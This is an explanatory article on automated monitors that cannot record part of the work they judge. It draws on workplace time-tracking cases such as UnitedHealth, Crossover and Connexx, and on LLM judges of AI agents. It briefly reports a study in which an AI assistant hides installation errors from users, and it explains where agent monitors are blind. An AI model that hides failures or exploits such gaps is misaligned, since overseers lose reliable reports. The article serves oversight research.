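# Automated monitors that cannot see part of the work they judge

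## What a monitor records, and how unseen work becomes a zero

An automated monitor is a system that turns recorded observations of a worker or an AI agent into a score or a verdict. Employers use monitors to judge staff, and *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists the tools used on office workers: cameras, microphones, wearable devices, and software that takes screenshots and tracks keystrokes and mouse movement. Developers of AI systems also use monitors, increasingly in the form of a language model that evaluates another model's output. In both settings, the monitor bases its verdict on a record that usually leaves out some of what the worker or agent did.

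AI developers rely on automated monitors partly because some AI work is too large or too difficult for people to check fully. The problem of how to supervise such work is called scalable oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it arises when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

### Activity, record, inference, score

Getting from the work to a verdict takes four steps. Activity takes place, a sensor records some of it, an inference turns the record into a statement about the activity, and a rule turns that statement into a score.

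A counsellor spends fifty minutes talking with a client and ten minutes writing up notes. Software on the counsellor's computer registers each second in which a key or the mouse moves. It registers 360 such seconds in the hour, all during the notes, so it infers six minutes of activity and gives a score of 10%.

A software agent (a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results) is asked to fix a bug in a billing program. It edits the code in a terminal, and a log records each command and its output. Then it runs the program's tests on a separate server, which keeps its own records. A second model reads the log and fills in a rubric, a checklist of five criteria that includes whether the agent ran the tests before finishing. It finds evidence for the other four criteria and marks the tests "not shown". "Not shown" earns no point, so the agent gets 4 out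 of 5.

Coverage is the part of the activity relevant to the judgement that would leave a record if it took place. A coverage gap is relevant activity that would leave no record. The conversation with the client and the test run both fall in a coverage gap. A gap depends on how the sensors are set up, not on what happened that day, so if the agent had skipped the tests, the gap would still be there and the log would look the same.

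Monitors commonly miss part of the work they judge. A researcher interviewed for GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) said that some tools do not measure research, reading or helping colleagues. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual setup for an AI judge as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing being evaluated, $C$ is the context the judge receives with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Files in the agent's workspace, database records and the results of running the code may show whether the agent succeeded, but a judge limited to $x$ and $C$ cannot get them.

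### Three things a blank can mean

A blank in a monitor's record can have three causes. The first is that the activity didn't happen and the monitor would have recorded it if it had, as when a counsellor types nothing during ten minutes set aside for notes. The second is that the activity happened but the sensor missed it, as when a loose cable cuts out while the counsellor is typing. The third is that the monitor could never have recorded the activity, as when the counsellor is talking and the monitor records only typing. Similarly, if an agent's log shows no tests, the agent may not have run them, may have run them in the terminal while logging was down, or may have run them on a server the log doesn't cover.

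These readings differ in detection probability, the chance that the monitor records an activity that took place. When that chance is close to one, a blank is good evidence of a real absence. This is why *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), on verifying tasks that run across several devices, requires a complete observation interval before an absence can establish failure. The detection probability is somewhere between zero and one with a loose cable, and zero in a coverage gap.

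Repeated observation helps when a monitor sometimes misses something, but not when the monitor can never see it. *Long-term monitoring of mammal communities in the Peneda-Gerês National Park*, a study using automatic wildlife cameras, counts a species as present wherever a camera detects it, but does not treat non-detection as absence. Its model uses repeated surveys of each site to estimate both the probability that the species occupies the site and the probability of detecting it there if it does. This works for an animal that the cameras catch some of the time. If a species never walks where any camera points, every survey comes back blank whether the animal is there or not, so repeating the survey adds no information.

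*What does a zero mean?* (Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues, 2019) separates true zeros from false ones in ecological data. A true zero may be random (an insect could have attacked the plant but didn't) or structural (the insect does not feed on that plant at all). False zeros come from an observer's mistakes or from a flaw in the study's design, such as sampling at the wrong time or place. In these terms, the loose cable resembles an observer's mistake, and the counsellor's monitor has a design flaw, since it samples the keyboard while the work is going on in conversation. Blasco-Moreno and colleagues advise removing false zeros wherever an analyst can identify them, which requires information beyond the count because every kind of zero is recorded as 0.

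Gaps in data also tend to affect some groups of people more than others. In *Missing data as data*, Basiri and Brunsdon (2022) imagine burglary counts for British postcodes compiled from insurers' files, which omit burglaries of uninsured homes. Uninsured households tend to have low incomes and so may also lack alarms. The data would then contain what Basiri and Brunsdon call a "phantom" set of unprotected homes that nobody burgles, and an analyst using the data to assess alarms could easily underestimate their benefit. The keyboard monitor would produce a similar error in a clinic. It would rank counsellors below billing clerks every week, and a larger sample would make the ranking look more reliable without correcting it.

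Reading a blank as a zero helps the party being judged when the monitor records faults. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation, and can easily assume that no error occurred.

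When different situations produce the same record, no later step can use that record alone to tell them apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that if two situations are identical in everything an evaluator perceives, then anything the evaluator computes from its perceptions, including its verdicts, is identical too. Distinguishing a real absence from a coverage gap therefore requires information from outside the record, such as an appointment calendar, the test server's own files, or knowledge of what the sensor can register.

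### Where the zero comes from

Zero-scoring means treating a missing record as evidence that no work was done. A small, reasonable-looking part of the pipeline can cause it, without anyone deciding that unseen work is worth nothing.

Hubstaff's *Activity & tracking*, a help page for commercial time-tracking software, explains how the software scores activity. It labels each second active or inactive depending on whether there was keyboard or mouse input, then divides the active seconds by 600 to get a percentage for each ten-minute segment. In the page's example, a person who types for 30 seconds and watches a training video for nine and a half minutes scores 5%. The error is in the label "inactive", which is a claim about the person, when the sensor registered only a second without input. By default, the software also marks a person idle after twenty minutes without input. Depending on the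 employer's settings, it then either offers to remove the idle time from the log or discards it automatically. A fifty-minute counselling session without typing or mouse use would run well past that limit.

Vendors know that their monitors miss some work. Hubstaff writes that people with scores of 75% and 25% can both be working productively, and it discourages quotas based on the number, although the same page opens by promising that activity levels show "exactly how productive" a team is. The freelance marketplace Upwork uses a coarser meter, which counts the minutes in each ten-minute segment that contain any activity. It warns clients that phone calls, reading and thinking will show up as low activity, and its *How to log time with the time tracker* adds that time without keyboard or mouse input may go unrecorded and need manual entry. But these warnings are in help pages, and a manager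 looking at a dashboard sees only the percentage.

In software for testing AI models, the zero is often a default value. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, has one label for a wrong answer and another for no answer. According to the institute's *Scoring Policy*, both become 0.0 by default, and the standard averaging step makes the conversion before any metric runs, which erases the difference. This is usually fair, since a model that received a question and returned an empty reply did produce nothing. But text that the converter does not recognise also becomes 0.0, and the institute's *Custom Scorers* gives the word "pass" as an example. The software agent could lose its point this way without any judge, if a script searched the log for a test result, found none and filled in the default.

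A rubric can also turn unseen work into a zero. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating grading criteria, instructs its grading model to return PASS when an answer satisfies a criterion and FAIL otherwise, "including when required content is missing". This is right for a written answer, because the grader has the entire answer. But an agent's log records only part of what the agent did, so a model that reads the log under the same instruction scores work missing from the log as zero.

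### Four ways to treat a blank

A designer who knows that the record has blanks can score them as zero, drop them, fill them with an estimate, or report them as unknown. This choice can matter more than anything the sensor recorded. The estimates below assume that the clinic's calendar shows a booked session, that 95% of booked sessions take place, and that seven in ten comparable agents run the tests.

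| Treatment | Counsellor's hour | Agent's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 6 of 60 minutes: 10% | 4 of 5: 80% |
| Drop | 6 of 10 minutes: 60% | 4 of 4: 100% |
| Fill with an estimate | 53.5 of 60 minutes: 89% | 4.7 of 5: 94% |
| Report as unknown | 6 of 10 recorded minutes, 50 minutes unknown: between 10% and 93% | 4 passes, 1 unknown: between 80% and 100% |

Some researchers defend scoring a blank as zero. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, counts crashed runs as failures and calls this conservative because it penalises models that crash. It also fills in missing runs as failures, a step it calls imputation. *InfraBench* (2026), which has agents operate computer infrastructure, gives zero to an attempt that leaves the environment too damaged for the checking program to run. Otherwise, an agent could earn a second try by wrecking the first. Medicine has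 long used a similar rule. Trials of treatments to stop smoking commonly count participants who do not report back as smokers, and *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* estimates from an informal review that around 80% of trial reports do so. All of these rules depend on a belief about why the record is blank, either that the agent broke something or that the participant probably relapsed. No comparable reason applies to the counsellor, who has stopped typing because a client is in the room.

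Dropping the blanks avoids blaming the party being judged for somebody else's breakdown. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), in an analysis of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, filters out runs that died of infrastructure errors such as login failures and crashed test environments, which make up roughly 27% of all trials. It keeps the runs in which the agent ran out of time and grades whatever state the agent left behind. Of those graded timeouts, 11.8% pass, so scoring every timeout as zero would have marked these passing runs as failures. But the records that remain after dropping the blanks may be a poor sample of the whole. The counsellor's 60%, for example, describes only ten minutes of note-taking. Inspect at least prints the counts beside the average. In its documentation's example, one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade give an accuracy of 0.5,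 with a note that the tool scored two samples and left one unscored. Inspect logs the scoring error separately.

An estimate uses what is known about similar cases. In the standard statistical method, multiple imputation, an analyst builds a model of the missing values from the observed ones, draws several plausible values for each blank, analyses each completed copy of the data and pools the results. *A general method for elicitation, imputation, and sensitivity analysis* explains that the pooled result includes the extra uncertainty from filling in the blanks. The method suits the loose-cable case well, because other note-writing sessions show what the lost minutes probably looked like. Keyboard data contain no recorded conversation, so the estimate for the session itself has to come from another source. In the table above, it comes entirely from the calendar.

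An unknown verdict means that the evidence does not settle the question, and it is recorded separately from pass, fail and zero. *CoworkerBench* (2026) lets its graders mark a claim about an agent "undecidable" for lack of evidence, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026) plans for unscorable runs by computing its results twice, once with those runs as failures and once as successes. Of the four treatments, this one represents the evidence most accurately, but it is often the least convenient. For example, one undecidable claim in CoworkerBench leaves the whole run without a score until someone repairs the claim or grades it again.

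### Faults that resemble a coverage gap

Other faults in a monitor can produce the same unfair score but need different repairs. One is a noisy sensor. Hubstaff's list of common causes of odd readings includes stuck keys, which register input while nobody is working, and faulty mice, which miss real input. Replacing the faulty hardware fixes these errors, but it does not enable the monitor to record a conversation.

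A biased judge has the evidence but weighs it badly. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, lists biases documented in language-model judges, such as favoring an answer because of its position, its length, or because the judge wrote it. Buying a better judge does very little to fix a coverage gap. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges, with prices 10 to 17 times apart, check the same texts for errors with and without the source material. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one large collection, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

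In one case, a user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not answer the question, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that received only this careful, modest reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the mistake.

The last fault is accurately measuring the wrong thing. GAO reports that constant monitoring led some workers to jiggle a mouse to reach arbitrary targets, and the sensor recorded that movement correctly. The counsellor's monitor arguably has this fault as well as its coverage gap, and closing the gap would not remove the fault. If the clinic added a microphone that counted the minutes the counsellor spoke, the session would leave a record, but a counsellor who talked over the client would score higher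 than one who listened.

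## Paid work that monitoring software does not record

In August 2022 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram into software that scores workers' productivity. Two of its cases involve work that left no trace on a computer. Carol Kraemer was paid only for time when software detected her activity, and she needed approval to add work she did on paper as "manual time". At UnitedHealth Group, an American insurance and health-care company, software marked social workers idle while they were counselling patients.

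*Some employers are using software to remotely monitor worker productivity* (Brancaccio, Schroeder and Dang, 2022) is an interview with Kantor about the findings. Kantor accepted that employers may have a business case for tracking staff precisely, but said that "the measurements are wrong".

### Idle at the keyboard

UnitedHealth's software began counting idle time when an employee stopped typing. According to Kantor, therapists and social workers accumulated idle time during sensitive conversations with or about patients, which could affect their pay and their chance of a bonus. *UnitedHealth Group, Allina Health criticized for digital employee monitoring practices*, by the trade publication Becker's, cites an employee who told the *Times* that the software labelled inactive social workers "idle" and then "derelict", even when they were visiting drug treatment facilities. The company also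 ranked them from 1 to 5 by activity. The employee had struggled to explain to a team of clinicians with master's degrees why the company was counting their keystrokes.

Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, told the *Times* that it monitors employees but did not say how many. It also said that no single measure can fully assess a team's productivity or a person's performance. That is true, but a second measure helps a social worker only if it records the counselling. All of this comes from what employees and a spokesperson told a newspaper, not from a court's findings.

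Workplace monitoring was common by 2022. *Bosses giving up the return-to-office fight have found another way to win* (Berger, 2022) repeats the *Times*' count that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track productivity. *Every Move You Make* (Jeffers, 2022), a law firm's briefing for employers, cites a July 2022 survey in which about 68% of North American employers with at least 500 staff used monitoring software. Neither figure shows how many employers base pay on what the software detects. Where they do, work the software misses directly costs the worker money.

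### One picture every ten minutes

Some monitors take occasional pictures instead of timing activity continuously. Crossover places remote workers with clients and tracks the workers with a program called WorkSmart. *Introducing WorkSmart*, Crossover's guide for those workers, defines a "timecard" as one screenshot and one webcam shot, taken at a random moment in each ten-minute interval. Crossover's reviewers check the timecards in the week after the work and dispute any that look wrong.

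The rule is older than WorkSmart. Xconomy's *ODesk Charts the Future of Distributed Work* (2011) describes how oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became part of Upwork, took screenshots of contractors' screens at random times. A contractor who had been watching a video could delete the screenshot, but then got no pay for that segment of time. Upwork still takes six screenshots an hour, one for each ten-minute billing segment. If a freelancer deletes a screenshot, Upwork also removes the activity recorded for that segment.

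Pictures taken at random times over a week give a fair estimate of how much time somebody spends in view. But as with the wildlife cameras, taking more pictures does not capture work done out of view. Somebody who spends two hours reading contracts at the kitchen table will be missing from all twelve pictures.

Under Crossover's rules, a contractor who reads a printed report at the desk for half an hour, in full view of the webcam, can trigger a dispute because the screen has not changed. Three consecutive identical screenshots count as "extended idling", and three consecutive timecards without the contractor in the webcam shot count as a distraction. Crossover also flags low activity (below 11% on two timecards in a row, or on five in total). It exempts anyone who is in a meeting, on a call, watching a training video or transferring large files, but lists no exemption for work on paper.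 It allows an hour of grace, so most contractors with less than 60 minutes of flagged time avoid a review.

One entry in the guide deals well with a gap in what the software records. Crossover's finance staff make payments through a bank's website that blocks screenshots, so the pictures on their timecards are black. Black pictures would normally cause a dispute, but Crossover lists the bank as an acceptable site and explains why they appear. Such a fix depends on somebody at the company noticing the gap and writing it down.

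Workers use manual time to claim pay for work that the monitoring software did not record. A Crossover contractor must get a manager's authorisation before submitting it, then name the manager and state the reason and the task completed, all before the week ends. On Upwork, the client decides whether to allow it, and Upwork's *Enable or Disable Manual Time* shows clients how to turn it off. Manual time is useful because it brings in information from outside the record. But it puts the burden on the worker, who needs a form and somebody's consent to bill an hour of work with a pencil, when an hour of typing is billed automatically.

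RemoteU's *Using your Worksmart Pro Tracker*, a guide for a team that used the software, explains that a meeting or training video may produce an "idle" card. It tells workers not to click at random just to register activity, but warns that they won't be paid for the card unless they mark it "not idle".

Kraemer sued Crossover and two other companies, ESW Capital and Trilogy Enterprises, in a federal court in Texas on 5 May 2021, under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours (PacerMonitor, *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al*, 2021). Jeffers describes a 2021 suit that matches hers but does not name the parties. In that case, the employer's software audited the worker's keystrokes and her presence on the webcam, and the employer did not pay for any ten-minute period in which a check did not find her working. The worker alleged that she often did tasks away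 from the computer without pay.

The defendants filed answers in June. In September the judge cancelled the first pretrial conference and ordered the parties to file dismissal papers. They filed a joint motion on 17 November to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means Kraemer cannot bring the same claims again, and the judge closed the case on 22 November. The suit that Jeffers describes ended in a settlement for an undisclosed sum. The court never ruled on the merits, so the case does not establish whether the ten-minute rule broke the law or how much work it missed.

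### Work before the clock-in program opens

Customer Connexx ran a call center in Las Vegas where staff clocked in through a program on their computers. They could not open the program until they had found a free workstation, switched on or woken the computer, and logged in, so it never recorded the start of a shift. It also never recorded the end, because workers clocked out before they logged off or shut the computer down.

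Berzon (2024) wrote the opinion in *Cariene Cadena v. Customer Connexx LLC* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The opinion describes workers who had no assigned desks and took computers on a first come, first served basis. Some computers were "old and slow", and a worker might try several before finding one that worked. Connexx required everyone to be clocked in and ready for calls at the scheduled start, and workers who weren't risked warnings and possibly dismissal.

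The company's rules also removed some of the time that the clock did record. Connexx forbade staff to clock in seven or more minutes early, and it rounded paid time to the nearest quarter hour. A worker who clocked in at 6:54 for a 7:00 shift would lose six recorded minutes to rounding. Fairer rounding would not have restored the minutes spent starting the computer before 6:54, because the clock never recorded them.

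Nobody knows how long the start-up took, because there was no log to check the workers' estimates against. *Time Spent Booting Up Computers Is Compensable, 9th Circuit Rules* (Cardman, 2022) reports that the workers originally sought pay for 7 to 12 minutes at the start of each shift and 5 to 8 at the end. In testimony, their estimates for the two together ranged from a few seconds to thirty minutes. One worker estimated a minute at most, another ten to twenty minutes on average. Some of this variation is real, because the computers differed and workers changed computers from shift to shift, but the estimates also come from memory.

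Connexx let workers ask for corrections in some circumstances, such as when a slow computer delayed a clock-in past the start of the shift. The two sides disagreed about whether a supervisor could also credit work done before the scheduled start. *Employer Might Have Unlawfully Failed to Pay Overtime*, from SHRM, the professional association for human-resources staff, notes that Connexx could reprimand an employee for using the correction process too often. That would discourage workers from reporting time the clock had missed, though the trial court found that Connexx "necessarily knew" that workers spent time on the computer before clocking in, because the clock was on the computer.

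Connexx could also have closed the gap easily. Workers already swiped security badges to enter the building. Connexx objected that the swipe times were unreliable because people sometimes swiped in and out several times before a shift. Berzon answered that Connexx could have workers swipe just before starting the computer and just after shutting it down. A wall clock near the workstations would also have worked.

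Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Finds Time Booting Up Computers May Be Compensable* (2022) reports the court's first ruling in the case, which rejected the argument that Connexx did not have to pay for start-up time because it had not hired anyone to turn on computers. The court's 2024 opinion reversed a second judgment for Connexx and sent the case back, partly to settle whether the time was too trivial to count. Neither ruling decided how many minutes of pay Connexx owed.

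Similar complaints have followed. *Customer Service Co. Required Unpaid Tech Work, Suit Says* (Spezzamonte, 2025) reports an allegation that a customer service company did not pay call center workers for setting up or troubleshooting their computers. In *Johnson v. Amazon* (2026), warehouse workers said that the health checks they had to pass before clocking in took 10 to 15 minutes on average. The Illinois Supreme Court held that state law requires pay for the checks, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That Employees Must Be Paid*. The legal dispute was over whether the checks count as paid time, not how to record them, but as at Connexx, the timesheet left out anything the employer required before workers clocked in.

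### Deducted breaks and missing errands

Some timekeeping systems deduct employees' usual breaks without checking whether they took them. If an employee usually takes half an hour for lunch, the software may deduct half an hour every day. Looman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*, gives the example of someone who skips lunch because of a heavy workload and is not paid for that time. Looman issued the document, numbered 2024-1, as guidance for field staff while heading the Wage and Hour Division, the part of the US Department of Labor that enforces federal wage law. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes software that deducts breaks by the second, even from workers who were unable to take them.

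The system's guess that an employee took their usual break may be right on most days, and it saves employees from clocking out for every meal. But because the guess relies on past behavior, it goes wrong on unusual days, such as busy ones. An employee who didn't clock out at noon may have forgotten to press the button or may have worked through lunch. The system fills in the usual break in both cases, so the timesheet shows an ordinary lunch and gives no reason to question it.

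Some software uses the GPS in a worker's phone to clock the worker in on arrival at a job site and out on departure. Even if it locates the worker accurately, it can miss work done away from the site. Looman gives the example of a construction worker whose employer asks them to pick up tools from headquarters, or supplies from a shop, on the way to the site. The working day has begun by then, but the software starts counting only on arrival. It also misses time spent unloading supplies elsewhere at the end of the day or travelling between sites.

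### What the law counts as hours worked

The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay covered employees at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, and at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. It defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work". "Suffer" here means "allow", so the act covers work that an employer lets happen as well as work it orders. Employers must pay for hours worked even if the time was unproductive or nobody recorded it.

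The Labor Department's regulations, at 29 CFR 785.11 to 785.18, describe which time counts as work. If an employer knows or has reason to believe that someone is working, the time counts, whether the person works at home or on the employer's premises. Short breaks of up to 20 minutes generally count. Longer breaks don't count if the employer relieves the employee completely from duty and the break is long enough for the employee to use freely. Whether waiting time counts depends on the circumstances. An employee who must stay nearby and ready for the next task is "engaged to wait", and that time counts. One of the regulations' examples is a firefighter who plays checkers while waiting for an alarm.

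A keyboard monitor would handle these situations as follows:

| What the employee does | Keyboard or mouse input | Hours worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a printed contract for the employer | None | Yes |
| Takes a ten-minute coffee break | None | Generally yes |
| Waits near the desk for the next task, with no set time to resume | None | Generally yes |
| Takes an hour's lunch, free of all duties | None | Generally no |
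| Browses the web on the work laptop after hours | Plenty | No |

The sensor records the same thing for each of the first four rows, but one of them is legally different from the other three. Waiting differs from lunch largely because of what the employer told the employee beforehand, for example that the employee may leave and need not be back until two o'clock. A keystroke counter cannot detect that, so an activity measure cannot define hours worked. It can be evidence of them, sometimes good evidence, but the legal test is whether the employer required or allowed the person to work.

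Looman drew the same conclusion in Bulletin 2024-1. Systems that track keystrokes, eye movements or web browsing "are not determinative" of whether an employee's time counts as hours worked. Looman wrote that in hotels and warehouses where software hands out tasks one at a time, employers generally have to count the gaps between tasks if employees must stay near their workstations with no set time to report back. Looman also warned that a system that records only time at the worksite may leave out travel and work done elsewhere. The bulletin did not forbid any of these tools, but it required employers to check the results because they must still pay for work time that the software misclassifies.

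Bulletin 2024-1 is no longer in effect as the US Department of Labor's advice on AI. It rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the department withdrew it because President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *Field Assistance Bulletins*. In the note, the department does not dispute anything in the bulletin about hours worked. The same page explains that statutes and regulations set the legal requirements. Those remain in force, so the rules the bulletin applied on waiting, breaks and permitted work have not changed. The page also still lists two earlier bulletins on telework, including one from 2020 on employers' duty to use reasonable diligence in tracking remote workers' hours.

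These rules protect employees. A freelancer who really is an independent contractor has no claim under the act and must rely on the contract and whatever manual-time procedure the client allows.

### Why employers monitor, and when records help workers

Employers have reasons besides suspicion for monitoring workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers*, which is critical of the practice, lists security, billing, project management and productivity among the reasons companies give. Aloi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting Worker Surveillance Risks Amid AI Regulatory Shifts*, argue that monitoring can improve compliance and reveal misconduct early. Kantor and Sundaram found that some remote workers do cheat, including people who held two jobs at once without telling either employer and others who passed their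 work to lower-paid subcontractors and kept the difference.

Allina Health, a Minnesota health system, gave its hospice chaplains points for each kind of visit or call, and some chaplains said the points distorted their choice of patients. Allina told the *Times* that the scheme had succeeded, citing improved patient satisfaction and employee engagement. Both claims can be true, because average satisfaction can rise while some patients lose a visit.

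In one Canadian case, an employer's records withstood a claim of unrecorded work. Karlee Besse, an accountant working from home for Reach CPA in British Columbia, lost her job in March 2022 after the firm compared her timesheets with records from TimeCamp, a program that logged the files and software she used. Her timesheets claimed 50.76 hours of work that the program had not recorded. Besse said she had spent much of her time on paper copies, which TimeCamp would have missed.

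Stewart (2023), in *Besse v. Reach CPA Inc*, decided the dispute for a small-claims tribunal and considered evidence beyond the gap in the log. Reach argued that work on that scale would have left other traces. Besse would have had to print many documents, but the printing data showed too little printing. She would also have had to enter the results into the firm's system, and there was no evidence that she had. Besse also admitted in a recorded meeting that she had "plugged time to files" she had not touched. Stewart found that she had engaged in time theft and ordered her to repay about 1,500 Canadian dollars for those hours.

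The printing and upload records made the case much stronger than the TimeCamp log alone would have. They covered the steps before and after the paper work, so the lack of entries was some evidence that the work had not been done. The same check would not work for a phone call or an hour's thinking, which need no printer and may produce nothing to upload. One specialist told SHRM that American employers may find it difficult to calculate an overpayment from electronic monitoring alone, because the employee could easily claim to have been doing a work task away from the computer.

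Records can help workers too. Law360's case page for *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021) links to a 2023 article in which workers' advocates blame tracking for underpayment, while lawyers for management argue that it can help resolve wage disputes. Both can be right, depending on what the tracker covers. At Connexx, badge times could have supported the workers' estimates, and would also have shown if any were too high. IEEE Spectrum's *The All-Seeing Employer* quotes a freelancer who liked having logged hours because nobody could question a 60-hour week when the invoice arrived a month later.

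Upwork's Hourly Protection guarantees payment for hours that the desktop app has tracked, provided that the freelancer meets its conditions. A freelancer who accepts the app's screenshots therefore gets some security against a client who won't pay. The protection does not cover time that the freelancer logs manually. A freelancer who spends an hour on the phone for a client can bill for it if the client agrees, but has no protection if the client then refuses to pay.

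## What a partial view can and cannot establish

TimeCamp's log could not show whether Besse had worked on paper, because it would have looked the same either way. A proof of a few lines shows that no verdict based on such a log alone can settle the question.

### The same record, the same verdict

Mahran states the limit in terms of partitions. The monitor's partition sorts all the situations that might have occurred into groups, called cells, so that two situations share a cell exactly when the monitor cannot distinguish them. If $P(s)$ is what the monitor observes in situation $s$, then $s$ and $s'$ share a cell exactly when $P(s) = P(s')$.

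In situation $s$, the monitor applies some rule $g$ to what it perceives, $P(s)$, so its verdict is $g(P(s))$. If $P(s) = P(s')$, then $g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$, so the monitor gives the same verdict in both situations. The proof holds for any $g$, whether it is one line of code or the best language model available.

Suppose the agent from the billing example could have edited the code, run the tests, done both, or done neither. Its log records edits but not test runs.

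| Situation | Edited the code? | Ran the tests? | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Edit |
| B | Yes | No | Edit |
| C | No | Yes | No edit |
| D | No | No | No edit |

The log shows whether there is an edit, which separates situations A and B from C and D, but it cannot distinguish A from B or C from D. Only four yes-or-no rules for deciding whether the agent ran the tests use the log alone. Always answering yes is right in A and C, and always answering no is right in B and D. Answering yes only when there is an edit is right in A and D, and answering yes only when there is no edit is right in B and C. Each of these rules is therefore right in exactly two of the four situations.

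In all four cases, the monitor can correctly tell from the same log whether the agent edited the code. A partial view can be enough to answer one question but useless for another. It fails when cases that look identical to the monitor have different correct answers.

Guessing at random doesn't help. If a judge answers yes with probability $p$ when the log contains an edit, it is wrong in A with probability $1-p$ and in B with probability $p$. The expected number of errors across the pair is therefore one, whatever $p$ is.

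Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested partial views in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, using records of AI agents that share a memory. In one example, an agent has to restore a server's encryption setting and keep it in force until a deadline. Two runs contain the same repair, but in one a later rollback undoes it. If the record includes the repair but not the rollback, the two runs look identical, although only one complied.

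Yu and colleagues built 450 pairs of runs. In 398 of the pairs, human annotators who saw the full evidence found that one run was compliant and the other was a violation. Only 4 of those 398 pairs initially had two identical records. When the researchers removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had reached the agent, the two records became identical in 328 pairs. Restoring that evidence made the records distinguishable again in 321 of the 328.

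The researchers chose evidence they expected to matter, so these figures do not show how often ordinary logs have such gaps. In a separate set of 360 naturally occurring runs, which gives some idea of the frequency, annotators found the evidence insufficient to decide in 29, or about 8%.

A more capable judge can still help by noticing evidence in the record that a weaker one misses. Suppose the billing agent's log has timestamps, and the agent paused for four minutes before finishing, which is about how long the tests take. A strong judge might notice a pause that a weak one overlooks. The pause is useful because it already made the logs of runs with and without the tests different. Once a judge uses every such difference in the record, more ability won't help it. Access to the test server's files would help, but only because it gives the judge a second record to read.

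Real logs contain so many details that two are rarely identical, so the limit is a matter of degree. The more often two situations produce the same record, the less any judge can improve on guessing between them.

### When a second monitor helps

Combining two monitors overlays their partitions, producing what Mahran calls the join. Two situations remain indistinguishable in the join only if neither monitor can distinguish them. A new monitor therefore adds information exactly when it distinguishes at least one pair of situations that no existing monitor can.

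Here is what three different monitors would add to the billing agent's log:

| Added monitor | Its own cells | Cells after joining it to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the terminal | {A, B}, {C, D} | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| Meter showing whether the agent did anything at all | {A, B, C}, {D} | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| The test server's own files | {A, C}, {B, D} | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |

The video might be far more detailed than the log, but it covers the same activity, so it doesn't help determine whether the agent ran the tests. The meter can't distinguish an edit from a test run, but if it shows activity and the log shows no edit, the agent must have run the tests. In every case, the server's files show whether it did.

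In Mahran's example, a judge grades twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution that it cannot tell apart. A longer rubric would add cells only if it covered the reasoning. A second observer that reads only whether the reasoning is valid is much coarser, with two cells, but together the two observers can tell all twenty solutions apart.

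It is easy to waste money on oversight by running the same judge five times on the same log. Averaging the five verdicts can smooth out random errors, but the extra runs add no new evidence.

Different judges can also be less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found that, because their errors were correlated, the panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors can have causes other than missing evidence, such as similar training, so this result does not measure a coverage gap. A coverage gap is a worse problem, because even nine judges with nothing else in common would all lack the same evidence.

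### Before the deciding fact appears

A record can also be incomplete because it was taken too early. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave AI agents pairs of office tasks that differ in one fact, which determines whether an action is allowed. In one task, an agent has to reduce a cloud-computing bill and could do so by shutting down a cluster of machines. Partway through, it looks up the cluster and reads that another team has reserved it and that stopping it is not allowed. In the paired task, the agent may stop it.

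Until the deciding fact appears, the two tasks have the same instructions, tools and random seed, so the agent reads the same text, takes the same steps and gets the same results in both. Any detector that reads the record up to that point must flag both tasks equally often. Fayyazi and colleagues call this the observability bound. It applies even to a detector that reads the model's internal activations, because the model computes them from the same text.

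They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on violations that came before the deciding fact appeared, and between 0.77 and 0.95 on violations that came after it.

The scores near 0.5 were inevitable because the paired tasks were identical before the fact appeared. The higher scores are more informative because they show that detectors can do well once the fact is in the record, though they still make mistakes. Outside matched pairs, a detector might beat chance before the fact appears, for example by guessing that clusters serving customers are usually off limits. But that guess relies on knowledge about clusters in general and would be wrong about any unusual one.

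Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that catching an early violation requires a second channel that fetches the deciding fact before the agent acts. A monitor that only scores finished work may just need to wait. For example, if counsellors write up their notes at five o'clock, a dashboard should score their work after that rather than at noon.

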